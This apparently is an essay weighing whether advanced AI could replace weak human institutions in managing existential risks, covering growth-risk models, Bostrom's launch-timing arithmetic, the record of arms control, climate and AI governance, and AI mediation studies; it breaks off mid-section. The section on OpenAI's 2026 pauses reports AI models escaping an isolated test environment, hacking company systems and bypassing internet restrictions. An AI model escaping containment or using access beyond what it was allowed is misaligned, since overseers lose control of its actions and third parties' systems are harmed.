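The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which people have the power to destroy themselves but not yet the wisdom to avoid it. If the danger passes, humanity could have a very long future. Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, argued in 2020 that economic growth could end this period, and that faster growth would raise the danger at first but improve the chance of survival in the long run. He acknowledged that catastrophe might be unavoidable if growth greatly increased risk and safety research had diminishing returns.

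Aschenbrenner has since rebuilt the model with the economist Philip Trammell in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). The paper begins with a world in which the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. If one stage of technology carries a risk of 0.5% a year and the world takes 50 years to get through it, the chance of survival is about 78%. At twice the speed, it takes 25 years and the chance rises to about 88%. If no later technology is ever safe, catastrophe comes eventually at any speed. So in this simple model, faster progress either helps or makes no difference, while stopping leaves the world in danger permanently.

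Wealth is a second reason to expect safety. A richer society gains less from extra consumption and has more to lose, so it will give up more consumption for protection. Risk may therefore rise and then fall as societies get richer, as some economists believe pollution does.

The argument is much weaker for transition risk, which comes from developing a technology rather than from having it. Suppose developers double their speed, so that a dangerous stage lasts half as long. If the yearly danger also doubles, the total stays about the same, but if it quadruples because rivals skip tests to keep up, the total doubles. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that speed can raise or lower this risk, and that a complete stop would minimise it. They say good policy can make speed more likely to lower it.

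In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and could easily be high. Their conclusion concerns technology as a whole, so it gives little support to speeding up AI ahead of the methods for controlling it. In the 2024 version, they state outright that it is no argument against regulating risky technologies. The argument from wealth also depends on governments choosing policy well. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and that getting richer does not remove this fear.

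### Why the dangerous period might not end

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he points out that people who consider present risk high usually blame new technology. Future technology will be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will keep rising.

The value of reducing extinction risk now depends heavily on how long the risk stays high. If it stays at 20% a century, humanity can expect only about four more centuries. If it instead falls to 0.01% a century after two centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth as much as 160 centuries like the present one. If the fall came after twenty centuries, the same cut would be worth only three such centuries.

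Thorstad examines three ways in which the danger might end:

- **Wisdom.** Humanity might become more united or more patient. But a country with 5% of the world's people that began to care equally about everyone would value safety at most twenty times as much, and he thinks the required change is far larger.
- **Wealth.** Safety is a global public good, so each country prefers to let others pay for it. Some safety technology is also dangerous, since equipment that can push an asteroid away from Earth can push one towards it.
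- **Settling other planets.** This would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 this century.

He also objected that Aschenbrenner's original model made risk depend on consumption, although the largest dangers come from technology. The newer model makes risk depend on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers the objection. His point about countries leaving the cost to others still applies to the argument from wealth. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he again concludes that the time of perils hypothesis is not well supported.

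In a footnote, Thorstad mentions that AI might put civilisation under a single entity able to manage every existential risk, but he sets the idea aside as too complicated for one paper. This is the outcome that matters most to the substitution view, and someone who accepted the rest of his case could conclude that AI is the only way to escape existential risk. However, his doubt about technology also applies to AI, which could invent new weapons as well as defences against old ones. In the timing model, this doubt means assuming that AI removes a smaller share of background risk. If AI removes none of it, existential risk gives no reason to launch.

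### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* uses a similar model but counts something different, the remaining years of life of people who already exist. Bostrom assumes that they have 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence would hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If an immediate launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises average life expectancy when:

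(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which gives x < 97%

If AI extended the average to only 60 years, perhaps because it could not stop ageing, the limit would fall to 33%.

A further version of the model calculates when to launch. It assumes that people have 40 years left to live, and so a constant 2.5% chance each year of dying before launch, which is far above any plausible rate of background existential risk. Under this version, if safety improves at 10% a year, it is best to launch once AI risk is below about 19%. An AI with a 10% risk should therefore be launched at once, whereas under the existential-risk model it is best to wait 23 years when background risk is 0.1%.

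Nearly all the difference comes from ageing. If AI ended an extinction risk of 0.1% a year but people still aged and died as they do now, the 97% limit would fall to about 4% and the 19% limit to below 1%. The paper is therefore mainly an argument about medicine, and does not by itself show that preventing nuclear war or engineered pandemics requires AI.

Bostrom notes that most people would not risk their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years, and that allowing for such caution lengthens the best wait before launch. He adds that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. He also expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a finished system to study. He summarizes his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI and then, in many of his scenarios, pausing for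 months or a few years before full use.

He warns that a badly managed pause could push AI development into military programmes or less cooperative countries, and that enforcing a pause could require a control apparatus that makes the world more totalitarian. He also writes that his analysis does not imply any particular policy.

### Häggström's objections and Bostrom's answers

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, considers the paper reckless. He objects first that it ignores future generations, whose interests were central to Bostrom's earlier work. Bostrom says his 2003 paper showed that very long delays could in theory be best for humanity as a whole if they reduced existential risk. Bostrom deliberately left that perspective for later work. Häggström accuses him of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest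 one when criticized. In his view, readers will conclude that the world should hurry, while Bostrom can say he only calculated what one moral view implies.

The paper also measures well-being, although people want other things too. Häggström suspects that many people would not accept even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in exchange for living to 1,000. He may be right, but surveys would be better evidence. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their relatives, but argues that it roughly cancels out, since the young want more time for their parents and the old want a safer launch for their grandchildren. This argument leaves out people who want humanity to continue after everyone now alive has died.

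Bostrom answered similar criticisms raised online. He said the 97% figure shows only when life expectancy would rise, and that it would be misleading to call such a risk acceptable. He defended working out the implications of one moral view at a time. He also argued that governments in practice care much more about their present citizens than about people who might live thousands of years from now. That is largely true, but it does not show that governments are right to do so.

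One critic pointed out that, under the basic model, two bargains have equal value. In the first, everyone faces a 97% chance of death. In the second, 97% of people certainly die so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would call the second monstrous, but it leaves survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replied that killing people to benefit others may be morally different from allowing a technology to go ahead, and that the second bargain has far more unequal results. His reply explains why someone might reject the second bargain, but not why anyone who cares about humanity's survival should prefer the first.

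Other critics asked why he did not give more weight to medical progress without superintelligence. He agreed that with better longevity medicine, people now alive would do best to wait longer for superintelligence. Progress against ageing would therefore weaken his case for hurrying, even if it did not reduce AI risk.

Häggström also insists on informed consent. Requiring it from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring support from a solid majority of the world's population. Defenders of an early launch could answer that delay also imposes deaths on people who never agreed to it. But those people would have died without AI, whereas a failed launch would kill people who were in no immediate danger. A global poll could measure majority opinion, but no existing body could make every company and government respect the result.

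## How well institutions have handled global dangers, AI included

Governments' record on earlier dangers gives some idea of whether they could enforce a decision about superintelligence. The table lists eight dangers that governments have tried to reduce. It includes both the successes that critics of the substitution view tend to cite and the failures that its supporters do.

| Danger | Main response | What changed |
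|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Countries have phased out about 99% of the listed chemicals |
| Smallpox | World Health Organization (WHO) campaign, intensified in 1967 | 10 to 15 million cases in 1967, none since 1978 |
| Nuclear arsenals | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) and US–Russian treaties | About 70,000 warheads in 1986, about 12,000 in 2025 |
| Nuclear tests | Test-ban treaties of 1963 and 1996 | 178 explosions in 1962, none confirmed from 2018 to 2025 |
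| Biological weapons | Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | Nearly 190 countries have joined, but there are no inspectors |
| Asteroids | NASA surveys since 1998 | Astronomers have found over 95% of the near-Earth asteroids at least 1 km wide |
| Pandemics | WHO Pandemic Agreement (2025) | Countries adopted it by 124 votes to 0, with 11 abstentions |
| Greenhouse gases | UN climate convention (1992) and Paris Agreement (2015) | About 23 billion tons of CO2 from fossil fuels in 1990, about 38 billion in 2025 |

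### Dangers that governments reduced

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in fridges and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol. At first it required them only to halve their use of CFCs, but later amendments required a complete phase-out. Every UN member has joined. According to a 2022 UN scientific assessment, the layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

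Few companies made CFCs, and DuPont, which made about a quarter of them, could expect to sell the substitutes. Members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in these chemicals with non-members, so a country gained little by staying out. Rich countries paid many of the poor countries' costs. Scientists could also detect cheating, because the gases collect in the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again after the Chinese government cracked down.

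Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. The Soviet Union proposed eradicating it in 1958, and both superpowers supplied vaccine during the Cold War. The intensified campaign cost about $300 million. Smallpox infects only people, its rash is easy to recognise, and the vaccine survived tropical heat, so health workers could find each outbreak and vaccinate everyone nearby. No government wanted to keep the disease. But eradication is less secure today than when it was declared in 1980. The United States and Russia still hold samples of the virus, and in 2018 Canadian researchers described how they had built a related virus, horsepox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000.

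Defending against asteroids requires even less agreement, because one country can find and deflect them for everyone. The United States probably gains more from its own surveys than they cost, so it has a reason to pay even if nobody else does. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about 33 minutes. But Congress had also told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres wide, which could devastate a region, by 2020. By 2025 astronomers had found fewer than half. Governments can neglect a danger even when no rival is obstructing them and the remedy is cheap.

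### Dangers on which cooperation stalled or reversed

The number of nuclear warheads has fallen by more than 80% since 1986. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Treaties deserve only part of the credit. The Cold War ended, and in 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union each began withdrawing thousands of short-range weapons without negotiating a treaty. But treaties made the cuts easier to trust. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year.

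Inspections under New START stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal between Russia and the United States to do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a successor. After six months there was no dialogue, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for the time being, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026) reports that the Kremlin was still complaining about the lack of talks in late September.

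The American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). It also had no timetable, and Vladimir Putin said it would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). One hopeful sign was that Xi Jinping's own remarks left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins any arms control. But Donald Trump said China wanted the United States to give up 2,000 weapons, and that this was hard for him to do.

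The record on nuclear tests is better. A 1963 treaty moved American, Soviet and British tests underground. The main treaty, from 1996, bans all test explosions, but it has never taken effect because eight of the 44 countries that must ratify it never have, and Russia withdrew its ratification. Even so, only North Korea is confirmed to have tested between 1999 and 2025. About 300 monitoring stations worldwide help make a large test almost impossible to hide. Very small tests are harder to detect, and the Arms Control Association reports that American and Chinese officials met quietly in 2026 to discuss American allegations that China had resumed testing.

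Monitors have no comparable way to detect biological weapons, since a laboratory that makes vaccines can also make weapons. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Negotiations to add inspections collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Ord pointed out in *The Precipice* that the convention's support unit had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. No country has openly used biological weapons on a large scale since 1975, but that may be because they are hard to aim and could infect the attacker's own people.

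For pandemics, the obstacle is more often money than secrecy. Companies had Covid-19 vaccines within a year, but by the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Under the WHO Pandemic Agreement, participating manufacturers would provide the WHO with 20% of their vaccines, tests and treatments during a pandemic, at least half of that as donations. In return, countries would share samples of dangerous germs. Governments adopted the main text before settling the details of this exchange. The agreement takes effect only after they settle those details and 60 countries ratify it. The United States took no part in the vote and left the WHO in January 2026. The agreement gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccinations.

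Institutions have handled greenhouse gases worst. CO2 emissions from fossil fuels have risen by about two-thirds since 1990, although efforts to limit warming have done some good. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the UN Environment Programme expected existing policies to lead to 3 to 3.5°C of warming, and by 2025 it expected 2.8°C. Unlike CFCs, fossil fuels have powerful producers in many countries. The Shenzhen statement that promised a nuclear dialogue also announced joint plans to produce more petroleum.

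The eight cases show that self-government can work against global dangers. They also suggest that governments are slow and unreliable when many parties must contribute or when cheating is easy to hide. Some successes last longer than others. Smallpox stays eradicated without annual negotiations, but limits on nuclear weapons lasted only as long as two governments kept renewing them.

### What a record without catastrophe can prove

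Supporters of the substitution view can reply that the record looks better than it should, because nobody would be here to count a war or plague that killed everyone. Survivors always find that humanity has survived, however dangerous the past was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper.

Suppose that in 1945 the yearly risk of nuclear war seemed equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%. The chance of eighty years without a war is about 92% at the lower risk and 20% at the higher one, so the peaceful record seems to raise the probability of the lower risk from 50% to 82%. But if any nuclear war would have killed everyone, anyone alive today would see a peaceful past in either case, and on this reasoning the probability should stay at 50%. Philosophers disagree about this step, because survivors are more likely to exist if the risk was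 low, and some philosophers treat their existence as evidence that it was.

The effect is much weaker if most nuclear wars would leave survivors. If only one such war in ten killed everyone, people in the more dangerous world would usually remember a war, and the same calculation gives 80% instead of 82%. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is therefore real evidence, though it cannot rule out a risk of 1% a year. For a danger that would leave no survivors, such as some forms of misaligned superintelligence, the absence of a past catastrophe is much weaker evidence.

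Near misses provide evidence about how well institutions handle global dangers that survival alone does not. On 9 November 1979, screens at the headquarters of North American air defence showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and so did the president's command plane for nuclear war, without him aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars, found no missiles, and ended the alert after about six minutes. Data from a simulated attack had reached the live warning system. The military then built a separate site for such tests, but the following June a faulty 46-cent computer chip caused more false alarms.

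This incident shows that the system could produce a serious error and that its cross-checks worked. Estimating the yearly risk from such incidents requires knowing how often they happen and how likely each one is to lead to war. Ten incidents in forty years, each with a 2% chance of starting a war, would mean a risk of about 0.5% a year. If the chance was 0.1%, the risk would be about 0.025%. Historians can count the known alarms, but nobody can measure how close each came to war. Near misses are therefore a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure the risk was tiny, but they do not show that it was high.

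### The circularity argument

Making AI safe is itself a task for institutions, which creates a problem for anyone who expects AI to make up for their weakness:

1. Human institutions are too weak to manage the dangers that already exist.
2. Advanced AI will remove those dangers only if its developers build it safely.
3. Competing developers will neglect safety unless institutions stop them.
4. Institutions that cannot manage the existing dangers probably cannot do this either.

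If so, the rescue depends on the competence it was meant to replace.

The problem gets worse if everyone leaves the work to somebody else. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes policymakers in Washington who believe AI companies have their systems under control, and people in the industry who believe regulation will fix the problem. It cites Google's chief executive, who called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but argued that humanity would become more likely to rally as the risk grew. These anecdotes come from people campaigning to stop superintelligence, but an executive who expects humanity to rally is relying on the institutions that the substitution view distrusts.

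An institution that is too weak for one task can be strong enough for another. Suppose that governments have an 80% chance of handling any one danger. Their chance of handling all ten of ten separate dangers would be only about 11%, so a person could reasonably expect them to fail at least once but still expect them to handle a particular danger. AI also has few leading developers, just as CFCs had few major producers, and these developers depend on huge data centres that are hard to hide. If governments could supervise them until one built a safe superintelligence, that system could then deal with the other dangers.

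But governments may have to succeed more than once, because each new generation of AI has new abilities and may fail in new ways. If ten generations each need successful supervision, the chance of succeeding every time is back to 11%. The task ends early only if a safe AI can prevent everyone else from building an unsafe one, which would give it some of the powers of Goertzel's AI Nanny. Until then, AI governance looks more like arms control, which needs constant renewal, than like the eradication of smallpox.

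A second reply is that solving the technical problem of making AI reliably do what people intend may require little cooperation. If one company found a way to do this with few resources, its competitors would probably copy it, because customers do not want AI that disobeys them. However, such a method would not stop owners from misusing their AI, and safety currently takes substantial resources. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for the company's new monitoring at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. A rival that skipped the monitoring could use that computing power for more research.

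The circularity argument is also a problem for critics who want to ban superintelligence, since governments too weak to enforce safety standards might be too weak to enforce a ban. Their best answer is that compliance with a ban may be easier to check. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but nobody yet has a reliable test of whether a very capable AI is safe.

### Hassabis on cooperation over AI

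Hassabis is also unsure that countries will cooperate on AI. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, he told Axios that AI rules work only when most nations agree to them. "It seems to be very difficult for the world to do," he said, citing climate change as an example of declining cooperation. The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the summit's statement, even though critics were already complaining that it had no enforceable commitments. About sixty countries, including China, signed it.

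He had no specific plan for getting countries to cooperate, but he wanted governments, companies, academics and civil society to work together, "hopefully, in time". He also called Google a strong supporter of open-source AI, which anyone can copy and modify, while asking how to stop bad actors from using it to do harm. Open-source AI complicates the comparison with CFCs because a company can give away an AI model by posting a file online, which DuPont could not do with its factories. His hope for a rescue by AI therefore depends on one of the replies to the circularity argument being right.

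### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment during internal tests of their hacking ability. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards for the tests, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then restored some of this work under tighter controls.

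On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. On 18 August it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards. The company's largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

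Within weeks, OpenAI paused training again, from 20 September to 1 October. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an AI agent in a training run had bypassed the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counted this as the second pause in three months. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the most advanced training now runs with no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

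The pauses show that AI companies can hold back despite competition. OpenAI gave up weeks of work on its most valuable product, though no law forced it to. But it acted only after its models had escaped, and its new controls did not prevent another failure the next month. It also decided for itself when the danger had passed. Its rivals did not have to follow, and Anthropic saw no need to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes security incidents at Anthropic and Meta too. In one, a Meta model hacked another organisation's system because a testing company had set up its internet access wrongly.

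OpenAI has since asked for outside supervision. In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements and said the company would support state laws until Congress acted. In November, four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, began assessments inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants AI companies to agree on these limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

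OpenAI's proposals also serve its own interests, because a company that has already paid for safeguards gains if its rivals must pay for them too. They are still significant, because a firm that expects to build superintelligence is asking for the kind of agreement that proponents of the substitution view consider unrealistic.

### Laws and international agreements on AI

Three American states have passed laws on advanced AI before Congress has. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers, and gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must report critical incidents within 72 hours and face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE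 Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws give the public and regulators information that only the companies had before, but they do little to make an unsafe project unprofitable. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers. The European Union's AI Act allows larger fines, up to 3% of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models. Legal duties have already affected what companies publish. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks under both the California law and the EU act, including some from models that the company uses only internally.

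The federal government has relied more on requests. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model in stages and approved access customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. A government can do this without waiting for a new law. But in August Axios described the federal review process as voluntary and noted that its details were not public, so outsiders could not judge how strict it was. Meanwhile, some members of Congress were preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

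International agreements are weaker still. In 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that the most capable AI could cause catastrophic harm but required nothing of the companies that build it. The Council of Europe opened a binding AI treaty for signature in 2024. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, exempts national defence, and sets no limit on how capable a system may be. The Arms Control Association's list of main points from the Shenzhen statement did not include AI, although two of the three countries there lead the world in AI.

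Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in their supplement that, as of August 2025, governments had "yet to muster anything approaching a serious response" to the danger. The state laws are a start, and they came faster than the Montreal Protocol, which took 13 years from the first scientific warning. But AI is changing much faster than the ozone layer did, and Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028. This delay supports the substitution view's complaint that institutions are slow, but it also makes it riskier to rely on the AI those institutions are supposed to supervise. Critics who say that governments can act have better evidence than they had in 2025, though most of it concerns disclosure. An agreement to limit AI capability would need a way to check what happens inside data centres, or it could fail as the ban on biological weapons did in the Soviet Union.

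## Whether AI can bring about agreement as well as inventions

Governments can leave a shared problem unsolved because they do not know what would work, because they do not trust one another to do it, or because some of them would lose by it. A very intelligent adviser could help a lot with the lack of knowledge and somewhat with the lack of trust, but it would find opposed interests much harder to resolve.

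### A bargain over a river

Suppose an upstream country has a dam and releases most of its water in winter, when people need electricity for heating. Farmers in the country downstream need the water in summer. A new schedule would cost the upstream country $20 million a year in lost power and earn the farmers an extra $50 million.

If neither government knows this, an AI that models the river, the crops and the power market could work it out. It might propose that the downstream country pay $35 million a year, which would leave each country $15 million better off. The downstream government might still refuse because it fears paying for water that never comes. The AI could then monitor the river gauges and have a bank release each payment only after the water arrives.

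Any payment between $20 million and $50 million benefits both countries, but each extra million for one comes from the other, and nothing about the river shows that $35 million is right. If each government holds out for nearly all the gain, the talks can fail even though both know every figure. If the downstream parliament insists that the water belongs to its farmers and refuses to pay, the upstream country loses $20 million by cooperating, and a better explanation won't change that. Somebody has to compensate the upstream country, perhaps with access to a port instead of money, or force it to release the water. An invention could also help if it gave the upstream country another cheap source of winter power.

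Conflict can also cause ignorance. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) points out that both bargainers gain from openness, but whoever reveals something bears the whole risk that the other side will exploit it. So both keep quiet and miss deals they would prefer. Forethought designed its confidential mediator for this problem.

### What climate policy lacks

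Climate change involves all three obstacles, and people disagree about which matters most. In *Artificial Intelligence Won't Solve Climate Change*, Dotson (2026) blames opposed interests. He models energy systems for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. He argues that the world already has the technology it needs, and that fossil fuel interests and a lack of political will have caused most of the delay.

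Prices mostly support him. The International Renewable Energy Agency found that new solar plants in 2024 produced electricity for an average of 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, and new onshore wind farms for 3.4 cents. About 91% of new renewable capacity was cheaper than the cheapest new fossil fuel alternative. But emissions are harder to cut outside electricity. In 2023 the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that about 35% of the emissions cuts in its path to net zero by 2050 relied on technologies not yet on the market, many of them for heavy industry and long-distance transport. Lack of knowledge is still an obstacle there, and AI could help overcome it.

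Two 2025 studies estimated how much AI might reduce emissions in 2035 and how much data centres might emit that year. They are the IEA's *Energy and AI* and *Green and intelligent*, by the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues.

| Study | AI could save, per year | Data centres could add, per year |
|---|---|---|
| IEA | 1.4 billion tons | 0.3 to 0.5 billion tons |
| Stern and colleagues | 3.2 to 5.4 billion tons | 0.4 to 1.6 billion tons |

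Both studies estimate that AI could cut more emissions than it adds. The IEA's estimated saving is less than 4% of the world's current CO2 emissions from fossil fuels. It covers only existing uses of AI, so a breakthrough such as cheap fusion would add to it. But it also assumes that industries adopt these uses widely, and the IEA saw no momentum towards that. Stern and colleagues looked only at power, food and cars. Their higher figures depend on AI helping clean products spread faster, which also requires supportive policy.

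The added emissions are more certain, at least in the short term. A 2025 commentary from Project Syndicate put data centres' share of electricity use at 2 to 4% in the United States, the European Union and China, and at more than 20% in Ireland. Dotson cites a high-end projection from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that American data centres could use 600 terawatt-hours a year by 2028, which is nearly 13% of the country's electricity and more than Texas used in 2024. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) report that Google's emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, although the company had become more efficient and bought more renewable energy. They also warn of rebound effects, in which greater efficiency makes something cheaper and people then use more of it.

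The carbon emissions from this electricity depend on policy. Modelling by the Union of Concerned Scientists suggests that gas would meet most of the new demand under current American policies, while stronger clean energy policies would let solar and wind meet most of it.

Dotson also warns against waiting. He compares a United States that starts cutting now and reaches zero emissions in 2050 with one that delays and then cuts quickly, and finds that the second emits more than four times as much CO2. The ratio depends heavily on the length of the delay. If a country held its emissions constant for ten years and then cut them to zero over the next fifteen, it would emit 40% more than if it had cut steadily for all twenty-five years.

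He complains that most new computing power goes to chatbots rather than climate science. That complaint is weaker than it used to be, because the general-purpose models behind chatbots now do scientific research too, though very little of their work concerns the climate.

### If clean energy were cheap enough

Hassabis's and Schmidt's hopes for AI rest on the opposing view that cheap enough energy makes agreement unnecessary. Solar power is the best evidence for this. In 2024 Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels, more than a third of its power plants' capacity. Households and factories bought them mainly to escape expensive and unreliable grid electricity, and no treaty required them to. If AI made clean steel or jet fuel similarly cheap, steelmakers and airlines would have the same reason to switch.

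But cheap clean power does not remove every conflict. A new solar farm has to earn back its construction cost, while an existing coal plant can keep running as long as it covers its fuel and upkeep. At the end of 2024, American power and storage projects waiting for a grid connection had a total capacity of about 2,300 gigawatts, nearly twice that of all existing American power plants. AI can speed up the engineering studies these projects need, but it cannot make a landowner welcome a power line. Somebody also has to decide what to do for coal miners and for countries that depend on oil exports.

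Compensation is possible in principle. In 2021 a group of rich countries promised South Africa $8.5 billion, mostly in loans, to help it move away from coal. The United States withdrew in 2025 after a change of government. An AI could have designed a better financing plan, but the plan would still have depended on American voters and their president.

Dotson is right that most of the cuts available in the next decade depend on policy. But he treats political will as separate from cost, and cost affects how much political will a government needs. A carbon tax that raises heating bills by 5% is much easier to pass than one that doubles them. Inventions can therefore make agreements easier to reach even when agreements are still necessary. The cheap-energy view is strongest for products that people buy new, and weakest where the owners of existing plants, mines and oil fields would lose money.

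The mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 show that AI can solve problems people had failed to solve for generations, when a machine can check the answers. The proofs are not evidence that AI can settle who should pay for closing coal plants, because no program can check whether a division of the cost is fair or whether governments will stick to it.

### The Habermas Machine

Researchers have tested whether AI can help people agree, mostly in small groups with little at stake. The best-known study is *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, mainly at Google DeepMind. Their system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would come to agree.

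The study involved 5,734 people in Britain, usually in groups of five. It worked like this:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many statements that the whole group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system counts these predictions as votes in a ranked election.
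4. Members rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the members vote again.

In 75 groups, one participant acted as mediator and wrote a statement to compete with the AI's. Members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals.

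People's views also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group on one side of an issue and the share on the other, so a group split three to two scored 20 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion that was unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. In a comparison experiment, 372 people read one another's opinions without a mediator, and agreement did not change. So the mediation made a difference, but it may not have needed an AI, because views converged in a similar way when members preferred the human mediator's statement.

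Minorities did fairly well. They made up 29% of the divided groups on average, and the first drafts gave their opinions about 29% of the weight. That weight rose to 36% after the criticisms. However, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a follow-up essay, warns that the model that predicts people's votes may be less accurate for those who write in non-standard English.

Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. No experts gave evidence, and the system cannot check facts, so a group that starts with a false belief may agree on it.

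Endorsing a paragraph also requires no sacrifice. A person can accept a balanced statement about taxes without paying more tax, so the study shows more about misunderstanding than about opposed interests. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a deeper objection from the critic Volpe, who argues that aiming for consensus may conflict with free discussion, and that Habermas did not think discussion should aim for consensus.

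### Trials in which people bargained

In January 2026, Yang and Nyarko had pairs of Americans negotiate the sale of a fictional web address. In half of the experiment, an AI interviewed the buyer and seller separately after they had agreed on a deal, then proposed a revised deal. The revision replaced the original only if both accepted it.

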